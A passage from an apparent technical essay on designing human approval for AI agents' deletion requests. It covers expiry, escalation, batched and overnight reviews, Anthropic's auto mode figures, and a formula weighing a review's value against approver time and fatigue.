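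Escalation can help get the request reviewed before it expires. Gloo sends a reminder after one hour and more urgent ones after 24 and 72 hours. With a 24-hour expiry, only the first would reach Alice in time to be useful. A team could instead remind her after one hour and offer the request to a second storage colleague after four. That colleague should know the volumes about as well as Alice does. The request shouldn't go to the engineer who started the cleanup merely because that engineer is online, since the policy's choice of approver would then apply only when Alice responds quickly.

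Some deletion requests shouldn't expire just because nobody reviewed them. If a customer's request to erase personal data lapses, the data stays and the organisation may miss its legal deadline, so these requests should go to someone more senior as the deadline approaches. Doing nothing is also harmful when a full disk is about to stop a live service, although adding storage is usually safer than a hurried deletion.

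Stopping a task should also cancel its open deletion requests, which is easy to forget. Otherwise, if the engineer stops the cleanup agent because it has misunderstood the task, Alice could still approve its pending request an hour later. The store can cancel requests without a new status by setting their expiry to the current time. If the executor has already started, it can stop before the next volume but can't take back a call it has sent, so that deletion would have to be reversed during the grace period.

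### Batches, scheduled reviews and overnight jobs

An agent can save more time by grouping its deletion requests than reviewers can by answering faster. If the cleanup agent had filed its eleven reviewable volumes one at a time, waiting for each answer before filing the next, the waits and reviews would have taken about 3 hours 46 minutes (11 × 20.55 minutes). A single request for all eleven needs only one wait, though the review takes longer than 33 seconds because Alice has more to read. The agent should therefore look through the whole environment before filing.

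Approvers can also review requests in batches. If Alice checks the queue once a day and requests arrive around the clock, the mean wait is 12 hours. With 5% of requests escalated, the mean delay across all requests rises from one minute to 36. That is probably fine for cleanup work, and Alice is interrupted only once a day. But a 24-hour expiry no longer works, because a request filed on Friday evening would lapse before anyone saw it on Monday. The expiry has to be longer than the longest gap between reviews, which is about three days here. More can change in three days than in 20 minutes, so more of the approved deletions will fail revalidation by the executor.

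Blocking wastes the most time in unattended jobs. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Anthropic customers who use the company's classifier instead of permission prompts. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 pm. It ran until 5 am and had three pull requests ready in the morning. If an agent had stopped at 10:15 pm to ask about a deletion and waited for an answer, almost the whole night would have been lost.

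Nuro's engineers avoid this by blocking some commands, including deletions of whole directory trees. That works for their research agents, which improve software against a measurable score and rarely need to delete much. A cleanup agent can't work under such a rule, but it can file its deletion requests overnight and finish, and Alice can review them in the morning. The ten-hour wait delays nothing because nobody needs the result before then.

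Anthropic's figures give some idea of how much frequent prompts slow work down. Vorwerck writes that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic also reports that, at Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests.

The second figure doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference. Anthropic doesn't describe any random assignment, and developers who already produce a lot have the most to gain from fewer prompts, so they may have been the first to switch. They may also run more sessions at once or work on code that splits easily into small changes. Anthropic doesn't specify exactly whom it compared auto mode users with, or over what period. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality.

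Even if auto mode did cause the whole 25%, that figure would overstate the burden of reviewing deletions, because auto mode removes prompts for all kinds of tool calls and deletions are a small fraction of them. The figure is a better argument against prompting for every tool call than against reviewing deletions.

One of Vorwerck's interviewees, Chad Kunsman of the payroll company Gusto, turns auto mode off when he works on production infrastructure and checks every tool call by hand. He says he weighs the time saved against what the agent could get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be". A team can make the same comparison with numbers.

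### When review pays

A review is worth the loss it can be expected to prevent:

value of a review = *p* × *L* × *c* × *u*

Here *p* is the chance that the request is a mistake, *L* is the loss if the mistaken deletion is permanent, *c* is the share of mistakes that the reviewer catches, and *u* is the share that undo can't recover. Review is worthwhile if this value is higher than the cost of the review.

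Suppose a request to delete production data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a mistake, 10% of mistakes are unrecoverable, and each unrecoverable mistake costs $200,000. Without review, the expected loss is $20 per request. Volunteers using Hossain and colleagues' best screen caught 75.8% of unsafe requests. At that rate, a review would be worth $15.16. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, which would make a review worth $2.72.

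Test data gives a different answer. Suppose mistakes are ten times as common, at 1 in 100, but recreating the data costs only $500.

| | Production data | Test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a mistake | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Loss if permanent | $200,000 | $500 |
| Share that undo can't recover | 10% | 10% |
| Value of a review at a 75.8% catch rate | $15.16 | $0.38 |
| Value of a review at a 13.6% catch rate | $2.72 | $0.07 |

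If an approver's time costs $100 an hour, 33 seconds costs $0.92. On these assumptions, review is worth the cost for the production request at either catch rate, but not for the test request at either rate. This supports rule 3 of the staging policy, which lets the engine approve small deletions of backed-up test data by itself.

Wrong refusals add to the cost of the approver's time. On the best screen, volunteers refused 14.2% of the harmless requests. If each wrong refusal costs $10 in time to sort out, that adds about $1.42 to the cost of an average request. The total of $2.34 is still far below $15.16. But if a review is worth only $2.72, the margin is $0.38, and the cost of work delayed by the wait could easily exceed that.

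The two catch rates come from different experiments, but they give a plausible range for the same approver on a quiet day and an overloaded one. Suppose the policy sends Alice ten production requests a day, and someone adds 190 test requests. If the extra load took her from the higher rate to the lower one, each production review would lose $12.44 of its value, or about $124 a day in total. The extra reviews would also take 104 minutes a day, at a cost of about $174, and prevent about $13 of losses. Real fatigue would probably be more gradual and less complete, but reviewing low-stakes requests still makes the high-stakes ones less safe.

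The formula can understate or overstate the value of review. It treats a recoverable deletion as causing no loss, but a restored database may still have been offline for a day, so for live services *L* should include the outage and *u* should be higher. It also multiplies *c* by *u* as if they were unrelated. With rarely used data, approval and undo tend to fail together, so reviewers may be least likely to catch the mistakes that undo can't recover, in which case the formula overstates the value of review. Finally, a company that a single $200,000 loss would put out of business should be willing to pay for reviews well beyond the point where the averages balance, even if the average loss is only $20.

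Nobody has published a rate of mistaken deletions per request, so *p* is the hardest number to find. A team can look for its own rate by having someone carefully audit a sample of requests that the policy would allow. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which studies how much time AI saves once checking is included, gives a rule for the sample size. To claim that errors are rarer than some rate *q*, a team needs about 3/*q* audits in a row that find no errors. If errors happened at rate *q*, a run that long without one would have about a 5% chance.

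To show that mistakes are rarer than 1 in 1,000, a team would therefore need about 3,000 clean audits. At 33 seconds each, these would take 27.5 hours and cost $2,750 at the same hourly rate, and careful audits would take longer. A team with ten requests a day would need 300 days to collect that many. The result would also apply only to the audited kind of request and the agent that filed them, so the team would have to start again with a new model or type of storage. Most small teams will never have enough requests to justify skipping review for deletions where a mistake would be expensive.
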